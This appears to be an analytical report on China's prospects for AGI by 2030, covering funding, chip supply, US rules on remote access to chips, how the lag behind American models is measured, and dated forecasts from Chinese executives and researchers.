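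State money that reaches AI goes mainly into hardware. According to Huxiu, government funds have supplied 47 per cent of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, mostly state-owned, have supplied another 14 per cent. The government's direct share was about 30 per cent for AI cloud companies, while private investors provided most of the money for models and applications. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* also finds the heaviest state support in semiconductors. The three phases of the semiconductor fund total 687 billion yuan, more than eleven times the size of the AI fund.

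Private and state money are hard to separate, though. Wang reports that state bodies supplied 82 per cent of new money going into Chinese venture funds in 2024, after foreign investors had largely withdrawn. A private fund that buys shares in a model developer may therefore be investing mostly public money.

State investors' share of DeepSeek's two funding rounds, about 29 billion yuan, is the closest thing to a state budget for AGI research. That is a substantial amount for one laboratory, but Tencent prepaid three times as much for computing power in a single quarter.

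### Is money the main limit?

Tian and Wright think China's AI companies will run short of money as well as chips. Stan quotes Wright telling the *New York Times* that in the long run finance "will be probably more decisive". In the same report, Kyle Chan compares the companies to runners on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

The main worry is low revenue. Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion, less than 8 per cent of this year's capex and about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) gives Rhodium's figures for ByteDance ($4 billion), Alibaba ($2.4 billion) and Zhipu ($1.6 billion, up twentyfold since January). Revenue is low partly because Chinese models are cheap. A typical task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most of them, against $2 to $4 on Anthropic's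 Claude. Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than a million yuan a day.

The 8 per cent figure understates the return on capex, because much of that spending serves cloud customers, advertising and other businesses whose revenue Rhodium does not count as coming from models. Alibaba's AI-related products earned 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, or about 72 billion at an annual rate, as much as Rhodium's total for every model in China. Tencent credits AI with some of the recent growth in its advertising. A fair measure of return would include such revenue, but it would still fall well short of the spending.

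Rhodium's argument about the companies' other businesses is harder to answer. Chinese households are spending cautiously, which limits the cash that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu can move into AI. Profit at Alibaba's e-commerce group fell by 44 per cent in its last financial year, mainly because of a price war in fast delivery. American hyperscalers have far more profitable businesses to draw on. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 39 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Alibaba's had about 10 per cent on a slightly different measure, rising to 14.5 per cent in the September quarter.

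The fall in share prices has also spread well beyond Zhipu and MiniMax. Stan reports that the STAR 50, an index of technology shares in Shanghai, has fallen by 43 per cent since late July. Gross margins at the two developers dropped to 26 and 18 per cent in the first half of the year, so additional sales pay for less research. Stan quotes Liang Wenfeng as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Yet DeepSeek closed its second funding round in October, while share prices were falling. Investors seem to have become more selective about developers but are still willing to fund the best one.

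The large companies can also borrow much more. Tencent pays about 2.8 per cent on long-term yuan loans, while the big American firms pay an average of 4.4 per cent on their long-term bonds. Chinese platform companies have hardly used the bond market for AI so far. According to Huxiu's summary, they prefer banks, which require less disclosure and readily accept data centres as security. Moody's thinks companies in both countries have enough cash to keep up this level of spending for 12 to 24 months without much damage to their credit.

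If a company is limited more by chips than by money, its spending will jump as soon as supplies improve, rather than leaving available chips unbought. Tencent's record fits this pattern. Rhodium attributes the decline in its capex during 2025 to trouble getting AI chips, and Tencent's spending then rose sharply in 2026 as domestic production grew and Nvidia's H200 began to arrive. In November its managers blamed chip restrictions, not money, for a longer wait for the next Hunyuan model. The best evidence that money is the tighter limit is Wu's possible cuts at Alibaba, but it is ambiguous because City News Service reports that Wu also warned about the effect of new American chip controls next year.

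For the large companies, chips look like a tighter limit than money until about the end of 2027, but money could become the tighter limit after that. Tencent expects to spend less in 2028, and Alibaba wants positive cash flow by the second half of that year. JPMorgan expects growth in global AI capex to slow sharply by early 2028. A cut in spending then would hurt efforts to reach AGI by 2030, because it would reduce the supply of computing in the last two years before that date.

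### Could the state fill the gap?

China as a country can afford much more. Huxiu cites an estimate that the whole AI industry will account for only 1.5 to 2 per cent of national investment in 2027. The government could pay for several more clusters without much strain on the economy if it decided that AGI was worth the money. The weakness Rhodium describes is therefore a limit on what companies can raise by themselves, and Beijing could choose to remove it.

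Wang argues that a lack of funding is not holding Chinese AI back, and that apparent waste is how Chinese industrial policy normally works. Subsidies helped about 500 electric-car ventures start between 2015 and 2019, and some 400 later closed. The survivors were very good at making cars cheaply, and in 2025 BYD overtook Tesla in sales of battery-electric cars. Similarly, China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many nearly identical, and the competition that followed cut the price of using a model by more than 90 per cent.

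The comparison with the car industry fits the spread of AI well but the development of AGI poorly. A hundred competing carmakers can each learn to build a cheaper car, and each needs only one factory to begin. A frontier model needs a very large amount of computing power in one place, so dividing the money among 130 developers leaves each of them too small to build one. Semiconductors may be a closer precedent, because their hardest problems are also at the frontier, and more than a decade of investment by a dedicated state fund has not solved them.

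State capital is also less patient than its reputation suggests. Guidance funds nominally last 15 to 20 years, but Wang describes how this horizon shortens as money passes from a national fund to regional funds and then to smaller ones, which private managers usually run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Many insist that a company invest in their area, which can pull it away from long-term work. Private managers add redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back an investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as listing by a certain date. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include one. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable and could lose a home over a missed deadline, which makes founders unlikely to spend four years on continual learning.

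Some evidence favours government investors. Stanford SCCEI found that they tend to back AI firms that have produced less software than the firms private funds choose, and that these firms grow faster after the investment. This suggests that officials sometimes find good companies that private investors have overlooked. It is less clear that they could identify a promising route to AGI, because early signs of success would be much harder to judge than a young firm's software output.

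Public money is tighter than it was when China was building up its electric-car industry. *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (Boullenois, Tian and Gormley, 2024) found that the slowing economy was already limiting what Beijing could spend on industrial policy. Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) found that a growing share of bank lending has been going to state-owned companies and a shrinking share to private ones. Every leading model developer in China is private. ByteDance can borrow abroad instead, but Moonshot and Zhipu have little to offer banks as collateral.

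DeepSeek's second round shows that state investors will back a laboratory on its founder's terms if he has enough bargaining power. It closed a month after Tian and Wright predicted that the state would keep favouring chips over laboratories. One deal doesn't disprove their prediction, and few other founders could demand such terms. On ordinary terms, a fund that invests in 2026 and wants its money back in three to five years will seek a buyer or a listing between 2029 and 2031, whether or not the research has made progress.

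## Chips, computing power and the lag behind American models

A developer with enough money still has to find chips, which it needs to train new models, run the experiments that show how to train them, and serve customers. A chip can do only one of these at a time, so a company whose product becomes popular has less computing power left for research until it finds more. A shortage can therefore delay AGI by keeping models small, limiting how many ideas researchers can test, or making the company turn away customers whose payments would have bought more chips.

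In the transcript of DeepSeek's May 2026 investor meeting, which the company has not confirmed, Liang Wenfeng attributes even the talent gap between China and the United States to computing power. According to Huxiu's summary, he thinks Chinese researchers have simply had fewer chances to experiment.

### DeepSeek's 20,000 chips

The transcript is also the main source for how much computing power a leading Chinese laboratory has. Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, much of it added in the previous two months, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. That is an order of magnitude below the leading American level, according to Huxiu's summary.

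Liang said that the world's largest models had about 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token), while China's most advanced had tens of billions. These figures come from Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. A rough calculation shows how a shortage of chips produces such a gap. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of data. With 50 trillion tokens, a model with 50 billion active parameters needs

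6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 20,000 of them would finish training the smaller model in about three weeks. A model with 800 billion active parameters needs sixteen times as much computation, so it would occupy the same chips for about 50 weeks, leaving none for experiments or customers. The number of tokens is an assumption, and lower-precision arithmetic would shorten both runs, but the second would still take sixteen times as long.

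Liang said a run at the largest scale would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950. The Ascend 950 compares better with Nvidia's H100, which is much older and slower than the GB300. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates an Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100. By that estimate, 200,000 Ascend 950s equal about 100,000 H100s, five times what DeepSeek had in May, and would train the larger model in the example in about ten weeks.

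According to the transcript, DeepSeek could not afford such a run even if it spent all its new funding on computing. That was plausible in May, but DeepSeek has more money after its second funding round. The money from both rounds would buy about 66,000 B300 chips, the processors used in GB300 systems, at October's price of 19 million yuan for an eight-chip server. DeepSeek would still find the run very hard to pay for, because it would also need money for buildings, electricity and wages. The more basic obstacle now is that Chinese companies cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's most advanced chips.

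Some Chinese developers evidently get restricted chips anyway. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry. If the transcript is right, official sales figures understate how many chips Chinese developers have, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

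### What Huawei can supply

Liang sees production capacity as the main bottleneck for Chinese chips. He expects their reputation for poor software to improve within a year. DeepSeek has developed a programming language that makes it less dependent on Nvidia's software and reportedly reduces performance by only 1 to 2 per cent.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and its best chip is half as powerful as one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese factories to expand fast enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind until at least then, and that the gap in rated performance per chip will grow to about 17.5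 times by next year.

Huawei partly compensates by connecting many chips into one machine. The transcript describes Huawei's 950 SuperPod as comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which may well be true of the complete machine. But replacing each Nvidia chip with four Huawei chips makes the shortage of chips and memory worse. A few Chinese laboratories could have excellent machines while the country as a whole remained very short of computing power.

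China's supply of AI chips is larger than Huawei's output because other Chinese companies also make them. Nvidia's H200 chips have also begun to arrive, though Beijing has restricted purchases. Until November 2026, developers could also rent chips abroad.

### The American rule on rented chips

The United States already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but it seemed to allow those companies to rent time on somebody else's chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

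On 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek's reported total in May was about 27 times that limit.

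Splitting a cluster between buildings does not avoid the limit, because the department counts linked data centres together. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for Chinese companies. A developer could presumably still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would help it serve customers but be of little use for training a large model.

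The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems. ByteDance can therefore keep using rented chips abroad to recommend videos, but it would need a licence to train Seed's next large model on those chips.

How much computing China loses depends on how the department applies the rule. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), which gives them until mid-February 2027. Officials will consider applications case by case (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026), so they could still let some rentals continue.

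The legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise companies that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules. The department had also supported a bill that would have given it this power, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers were enough. It now maintains that its October 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

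Chinese developers trained the models they released in 2026 before this rule existed. Any effect on their test scores should start to appear during 2027.

### How to calculate a lag

Capability lag is a difference in test scores expressed as a length of time. The best available score rises only when a developer releases a better model, so the measured lag depends on which release one counts from.

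Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 from 1 January, 110 from 1 May and 120 from 1 September. The follower reaches 100 on 1 April and 110 on 1 October.

| Date | Leader's best score | Follower's best score | Time since the leader first reached the follower's score | Time since the leader was last no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 100 | 100 | 3 months | 0 |
| 30 September | 120 | 100 | 9 months | 5 months |
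| 1 October | 120 | 110 | 5 months | 1 month |

The two methods' estimates of the lag differ by four months on the last two dates, and under either method the lag falls by four months as soon as the follower releases a new model. A single figure for the lag therefore means little without the method and the date.

Raschka uses the first method. He takes the date a developer published an open model's weights and looks back for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The makers of the Artificial Analysis index often change its tests, so he uses a single early version to compare old and new models on the same tests.

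Epoch AI used a method closer to the second for its May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they resampled the test results many times and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average lag was four months. It would have been six if they had required the open model to score higher.

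They also found an average gap of 8 points on their index. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Estimates of the lag based on this one organisation's index are therefore four, six or seven months.

### Why one estimate is three months and another is seven

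By 3 December 2026, Raschka's estimate of the lag for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached 93 days, or about three months. The model scored 337, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. In October, Barry reported Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on those tests, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

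Part of the difference is timing, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after Epoch AI's comparison. The counting methods also differ, but the kind of task probably matters more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on cyber tasks of different lengths. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released about four months earlier, The Decoder reports, while on long tasks the lag was about seven months. An agent breaking into a network has to make many correct decisions in a row, so a small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large one by the end.

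Developers also train for well-known tests, which probably explains why *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on its eight private tests than on its nine public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result from September 2026, with open models about seven months behind on a test that asks models to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Developers are unlikely to have trained for this test. AGI by definition has to handle most cognitive tasks, including ones its developers didn't prepare it for, so the longer estimates seem more relevant.

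However, all these estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best Chinese model may be a closed one, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and may be closer to the frontier than Raschka's figure suggests. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly, using data up to December 2025, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, and every model at the frontier was American.

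### What a lag leaves out

If an American laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a lag of three months measured from its release is really six. During those months of internal use, its researchers also have a better assistant than anyone in China does.

Tests can also become too easy. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, completed nearly all the longest tasks in AISI's limited cyber tests, even with a cap on tokens. Without the cap, AISI could no longer have reliably estimated the length of tasks the models could complete. Once the leading model scores close to the maximum, another model can match its score while remaining well behind in ability.

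DeepSeek V3's measured lag depends heavily on the tests used. On tests from its own era, SemiAnalysis gives it 94.1 points in December 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5, so it had practically caught up. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the same model 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, the widest gap in that series. The older tests presumably had too few hard questions left to separate the best models.

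The difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and the next models improved faster still. A developer six and a half months behind can complete tasks about 57 per cent as long as the leader's at the slower rate, but only 38 per cent as long at the faster one.

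Distillation may also be shortening the lag. Within a week of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks K3 is too good for distillation to explain more than a small part of its quality. That is reasonable, but a model's quality alone cannot show how its developer obtained the training data.

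#### Following and finding

The lag also measures how fast Chinese developers follow, which may be a poor guide to how fast they could find something new. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek's researchers still had to work out the method, but they knew that one existed and roughly what the result should look like, which avoids many failed experiments.

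That saving may help explain how Chinese developers keep up despite having so few chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, so Moonshot got nearly the same result about six months later with a ninth or less of the computing power. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and neither figure includes the experiments before the final run, for which a pioneer probably uses much more computing power than a follower.

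Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making new kinds of task possible. Chinese developers could still reach AGI soon after it arrives elsewhere if they can infer how it works and have enough chips to reproduce it. But if AGI depends on continual learning, nobody has yet shown them a working method to follow. A three-month lag on existing tests does not indicate how long Liang's team would take to find one by itself.

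### Is the gap closing or widening?

The lag behind American models has shrunk considerably on the Artificial Analysis index. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag of the best open models fell from nearly 10 months at the end of 2024 to 2–3.5 months by mid-2026. In Raschka's series, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it appeared, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag also shrank in AISI's results, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

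Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has published an even more hopeful estimate. It measured progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR, the research group that produces the underlying data, has put the doubling time for AI software engineering at about 4.2 months since late 2024. If closed models improved at that rate, open models would take nearly five years to catch up. The forecast is not worth much when a small change in one growth rate alters it this much, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly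 advocacy for open models.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly an impressive result can fade. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, in the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Lambert reported that it was second on the Vals AI index, which tests practical work. By early September it was tenth on the second version of that index, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in first place, though both the test and the competition had changed.

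Some direct evidence, though not strong, suggests that the gap is widening. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In the comparison of public and private tests, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out. This partly explains the disagreement about the trend, since yaroslavvb's series was at its widest only a month earlier. The American government evaluated DeepSeek in May 2026, and a forum discussion of the results was titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One participant thought DeepSeek might be tuned for public tests, but noted a less charitable explanation, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run.

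The supply of chips gives a better reason to expect a wider gap. American companies are spending several times as much on computing, Huawei's chips are falling further behind Nvidia's in their stated specifications, and the largest American models already have about ten times as many active parameters as Chinese ones. These differences have not yet produced a much larger lag, which needs explaining. Lambert is also surprised by this, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions. He considers open-model laboratories technically strong at keeping pace on established tests, but thinks closed models are more robust and generally useful than open ones with similar scores. He suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

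The measurements so far suggest a lag of a few months that varies with each release and has no clear long-term trend. I expect it to grow in 2027 if Washington refuses most licences for rented chips, because Huawei cannot replace them that quickly. If Chinese developers spend ten months without large rented clusters and the lag has not grown by the end of 2027, followers probably need far less computing power than the rule's supporters assume.

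## What Chinese executives and scientists say about dates

Estimating when a Chinese developer will reach AGI requires both the lag behind American models and the year in which the leading developer gets there. Test scores don't give that year. The people who build China's models might have a better idea than outsiders, and several have named years or odds in public, but most of their predictions are about something other than AGI. The best known come from a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 and are about which country will be ahead.

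### The AGI-Next meeting

Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading. The speakers included Zhipu's Tang Jie, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, Tencent's Yao Shunyu, and Alibaba's Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), the technical lead of the Qwen models. Nobody from DeepSeek took part. The panel discussion has two English versions: ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, which cuts the event to about half its length, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

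Near the end, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years (between January 2029 and January 2031), and what would have to happen first.

Lin called this a dangerous question and talked about computing power instead. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 per cent, and added that even this was optimistic. Bloomberg reported the figure as less than 20 per cent, but both transcripts give it as 20 per cent. Bloomberg also said the estimate was for a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs. The moderator had asked only about being in the lead, which a company might achieve by executing known methods better.

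Lin's reasons are more informative than his number. He thought the United States had between ten and a hundred times as much computing power as China. He also thought OpenAI and its peers put much of theirs into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to meet delivery commitments. Chinese companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips, so his account is useful evidence against the idea that Alibaba was putting AGI research first in January. As a research leader, though, Lin had an interest in saying this, since complaining of a shortage could help him get more chips.

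Yao was much more hopeful and called the probability "quite high". He argued that Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. But he said China would have to overcome its shortage of advanced chips, which would take lithography machines and better software. Its AI companies would also need business customers who pay well, at home or abroad, and more of its researchers would have to take risks on unproven ideas. Yao thought this last condition might be the central problem. He said Chinese researchers are confident of mastering a method within months once somebody has shown that it works, but few want to work on continual learning when nobody knows whether it can be done.

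Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked Yao which company was most likely to lead if a new paradigm emerged in 2027, and Yao had chosen OpenAI. His optimism therefore seems to rest on China overtaking through better execution, or on a change in research culture that had not yet happened. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* presents three to five years as Yao's own estimate of how long China needs to catch up. In the transcripts, the moderator introduced that period in a question, and Yao answered by giving odds.

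Tang warned that the gap with the United States might still be widening. He said Chinese models were doing well among open models, but the best American ones were closed, so people were reading too much into that success. Geopolitechs quotes him as saying only that the gap may not have narrowed. Public tests over the following months show no clear widening, and on some indexes the gap shrank. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that the speakers agreed the gap was wide and could grow, which overstates their agreement. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the fourth panellist, recalled how quickly China had caught up in internet services, and was most hopeful about consumer products. Neither he nor Tang gave odds.

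All these answers are about overtaking, so Lin's 20 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that China will have AGI by 2030, or an upper or lower limit on that chance. If an American company reached AGI in the middle of 2028 and a Chinese one followed nine months later, China would have AGI before 2030 even though it had failed to take the lead, the outcome to which Lin gave 80 per cent. A Chinese company could also be the world leader in 2030 because it had the best coding agent, even if nobody reached AGI until 2045.

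### Dated statements

The table lists the AGI-Next predictions alongside other predictions that include a date, a probability or both. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the table shows the corresponding calendar years.

| Speaker and post | Said | Prediction | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, head of Baidu | May 2024 | AGI | After 2034 | None |
| Liang Wenfeng, head of DeepSeek | July 2024 | AGI | 2026, 2029 or 2034 | None; certain within his lifetime |
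| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | 2024 | AGI | 2039–44 | None |
| Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu | September 2025 | AI better than people in some respects | 2030 | "May" |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek researcher | November 2025 | AI replaces most human labour | 2035–45 | "May" |
| Kai-Fu Lee, head of 01.AI | About 2026 | AI able to do 90 per cent of human tasks | About 2028–29 | None |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | The leading AI company is Chinese | 2029–31 | 20 per cent |
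| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026 | The same | 2029–31 | "Quite high" |
| Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu | January 2026 | A new paradigm in AI | 2026 | "Definitely" |
| Liang Wenfeng | May 2026 | DeepSeek achieves AGI | No date | Certain if the team stays together |
| Yao Maoqing, co-founder of AgiBot | September 2026 | Robot AI reaches the level of GPT-3.5 | 2029–31 | None |
| Wang Xingxing, head of Unitree | October 2026 | A "ChatGPT moment" for humanoid robots | 2027–28 | None |

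In 2024, Robin Li told the VivaTech conference in Paris that AGI was more than ten years away, when others were talking about two or five. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, said that year that he expected it to take 15 to 20 years. He thought AI would master information first, then the physical world and finally biology. Both men were judging from models much weaker than today's, and they may have changed their minds since, though neither has publicly withdrawn his forecast.

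The earliest date for something close to AGI comes from a summary published by Fudan University of a conversation between Kai-Fu Lee and Jiang Changjian, an academic who works on AI governance. According to the summary, AI able to complete 90 per cent of human tasks will emerge within two to three years. That is more than the 80 per cent Eddie Wu has used in describing AGI, and it would meet most definitions based on cognitive tasks. But the summary attributes the prediction to "the dialogue" rather than to Lee, and it doesn't explain how to count the tasks. The prediction also concerns AI in general, so the first such system could be American. It would help to sell teams of AI agents, which businesses will begin deploying in 2026 according to the same summary, and Lee's company, 01.AI, works in that market.

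Chen Deli of DeepSeek described a much slower change. According to DIGITIMES, Chen expected people and AI to work well together for three to five years, and AI to begin replacing some occupations in five to ten years. It might replace most human labour only after ten to twenty years. Counting from November 2025, AI would start to take over jobs in about 2030, a year or two after Lee's date for 90 per cent.

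Lee and Chen may disagree less than this suggests, because AI could be able to do a task well before it replaces the person who does it. Employers need time to reorganise, customers may prefer people, and laws may require a human signature. Chen's dates are compatible with AGI around 2030 if adoption takes ten years, and equally compatible with AGI in 2040 if adoption is very fast, so they are weak evidence of when Chen expects AGI itself.

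#### Zhipu's chief executive on superintelligence

In September 2025, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that superintelligence might be available by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects, according to a Reuters report in Business Day (2025). He was speaking soon after OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade. The first half of Zhang's statement is easy to misread as a similar forecast, but the headlines in both Business Day and The Standard, a Hong Kong paper, played the idea down. The Standard's headline was *Chinas Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*.

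AI that beats people only in some respects is not superintelligence in the usual sense. Such AI already existed in 2025, since chess programs had been beating people for decades. Zhang also said that the concept was too vague for a specific timeline. His remarks are evidence that he did not expect full superintelligence by 2030, but they are not evidence of when he expected AGI.

#### Robots

Two leaders of Chinese robot companies gave dates this autumn for nearly the same milestone. AgiBot's Yao Maoqing expects the AI that controls robots to reach the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in three to five years (Ang, 2026, *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years*). Six weeks later, Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said the "ChatGPT moment" for humanoid robots was one to two years away (China Daily, 2026, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT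 moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*). Wang's estimate is earlier than Yao's range, although Yao had said that opinions on timing differed somewhat but fell within it.

Neither was predicting AGI, but their dates matter if AGI is defined to include physical work. If Yao is right, robots in 2030 will be about as capable in their field as chatbots were in 2022, so they would not yet replace plumbers, even if AI had already replaced accountants.

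#### Those who give no date

Yang Zhilin has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, which indicates how long he is prepared to work on it but not when he expects to finish. At AGI-Next, he spoke mainly about getting more out of each token of training data and handling longer texts. He argued that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, but he did not offer a timetable.

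Zhu Songchun does not give a year in his interview with CGTN either. He already counts Tong Tong as an AGI agent, but he does not predict when it will develop adult-level abilities.

In September 2026, 35 researchers published a paper about what they called the last AI built by humans, which The Rundown AI covered in *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they came from ByteDance, a leading company, as well as Tsinghua and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The paper describes five levels of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. At first, the AI carries out improvements that engineers have specified. Later it chooses how to improve, decides what new data or experience it needs, and adapts after release. At the last level, it improves the methods of improvement.

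The researchers expect the route to be clearer in software than in robotics or scientific discovery, but they set no dates. Liang's staircase and Wu's three stages also give an order of events without dates. The order is probably easier to predict than the timing.

### What changed during 2026

Tang has spoken about AGI repeatedly during the year. On 8 January, the day Zhipu listed, he wrote in a letter to staff that nobody, including his own company, could define AGI precisely or describe the technical route to it. 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese financial newspaper, published the letter.

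Two days later, at AGI-Next, Tang said he was certain that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026, though he was not sure Zhipu would find it. His candidates were continual learning, memory and combining text with other kinds of data. He argued that adding more data and computing was bringing smaller returns at very high cost, and that such pressure tends to produce new ideas. Lin was more cautious and thought a real breakthrough in memory would take at least another year. Yao expected gradual change, parts of which had already begun.

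By July, Tang had defined AGI in a memo that the technology outlet 36Kr obtained. He described it as the sum of all human intelligence, not merely the wisdom of one genius. He said it should be able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, and called this the only standard for judging whether AGI had arrived. This is a far higher bar than matching people at most cognitive tasks. Almost no human has ever met it, and an AI that could competently do every office job in China would also fail it.

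Tang had also changed his mind about what was missing. Memory, continual learning and self-judgement were the problems that were supposed to produce a new paradigm in 2026. Tang wrote that they had once seemed to need one, but that existing methods were now gradually solving them. He said longer inputs combined with document search were coming close to memory, and more frequent model releases were coming close to continual learning.

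There is some doubt about how far they had shrunk. Retraining a model every two months can add general knowledge, but the model still does not retain how a particular customer likes its accounts done. Liang was referring to that ability in May when he said that nobody had found a good method. Tang and Liang, speaking two months apart about the same technology, disagreed about whether its main problem was on the way to being solved.

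Citing a Google DeepMind report, Tang wrote in the memo that if the number of running AGI systems grew tenfold a year, it would reach 100 million after five years. This implies a start of about 1,000 systems. The five years begin only once AGI exists, so the calculation does not predict when AGI will arrive. Tang also wrote that Zhipu would invest for two years in very long tasks, autonomous agents, self-training and safety. The programme would run until the middle of 2028, but Tang did not promise that it would produce AGI by then.

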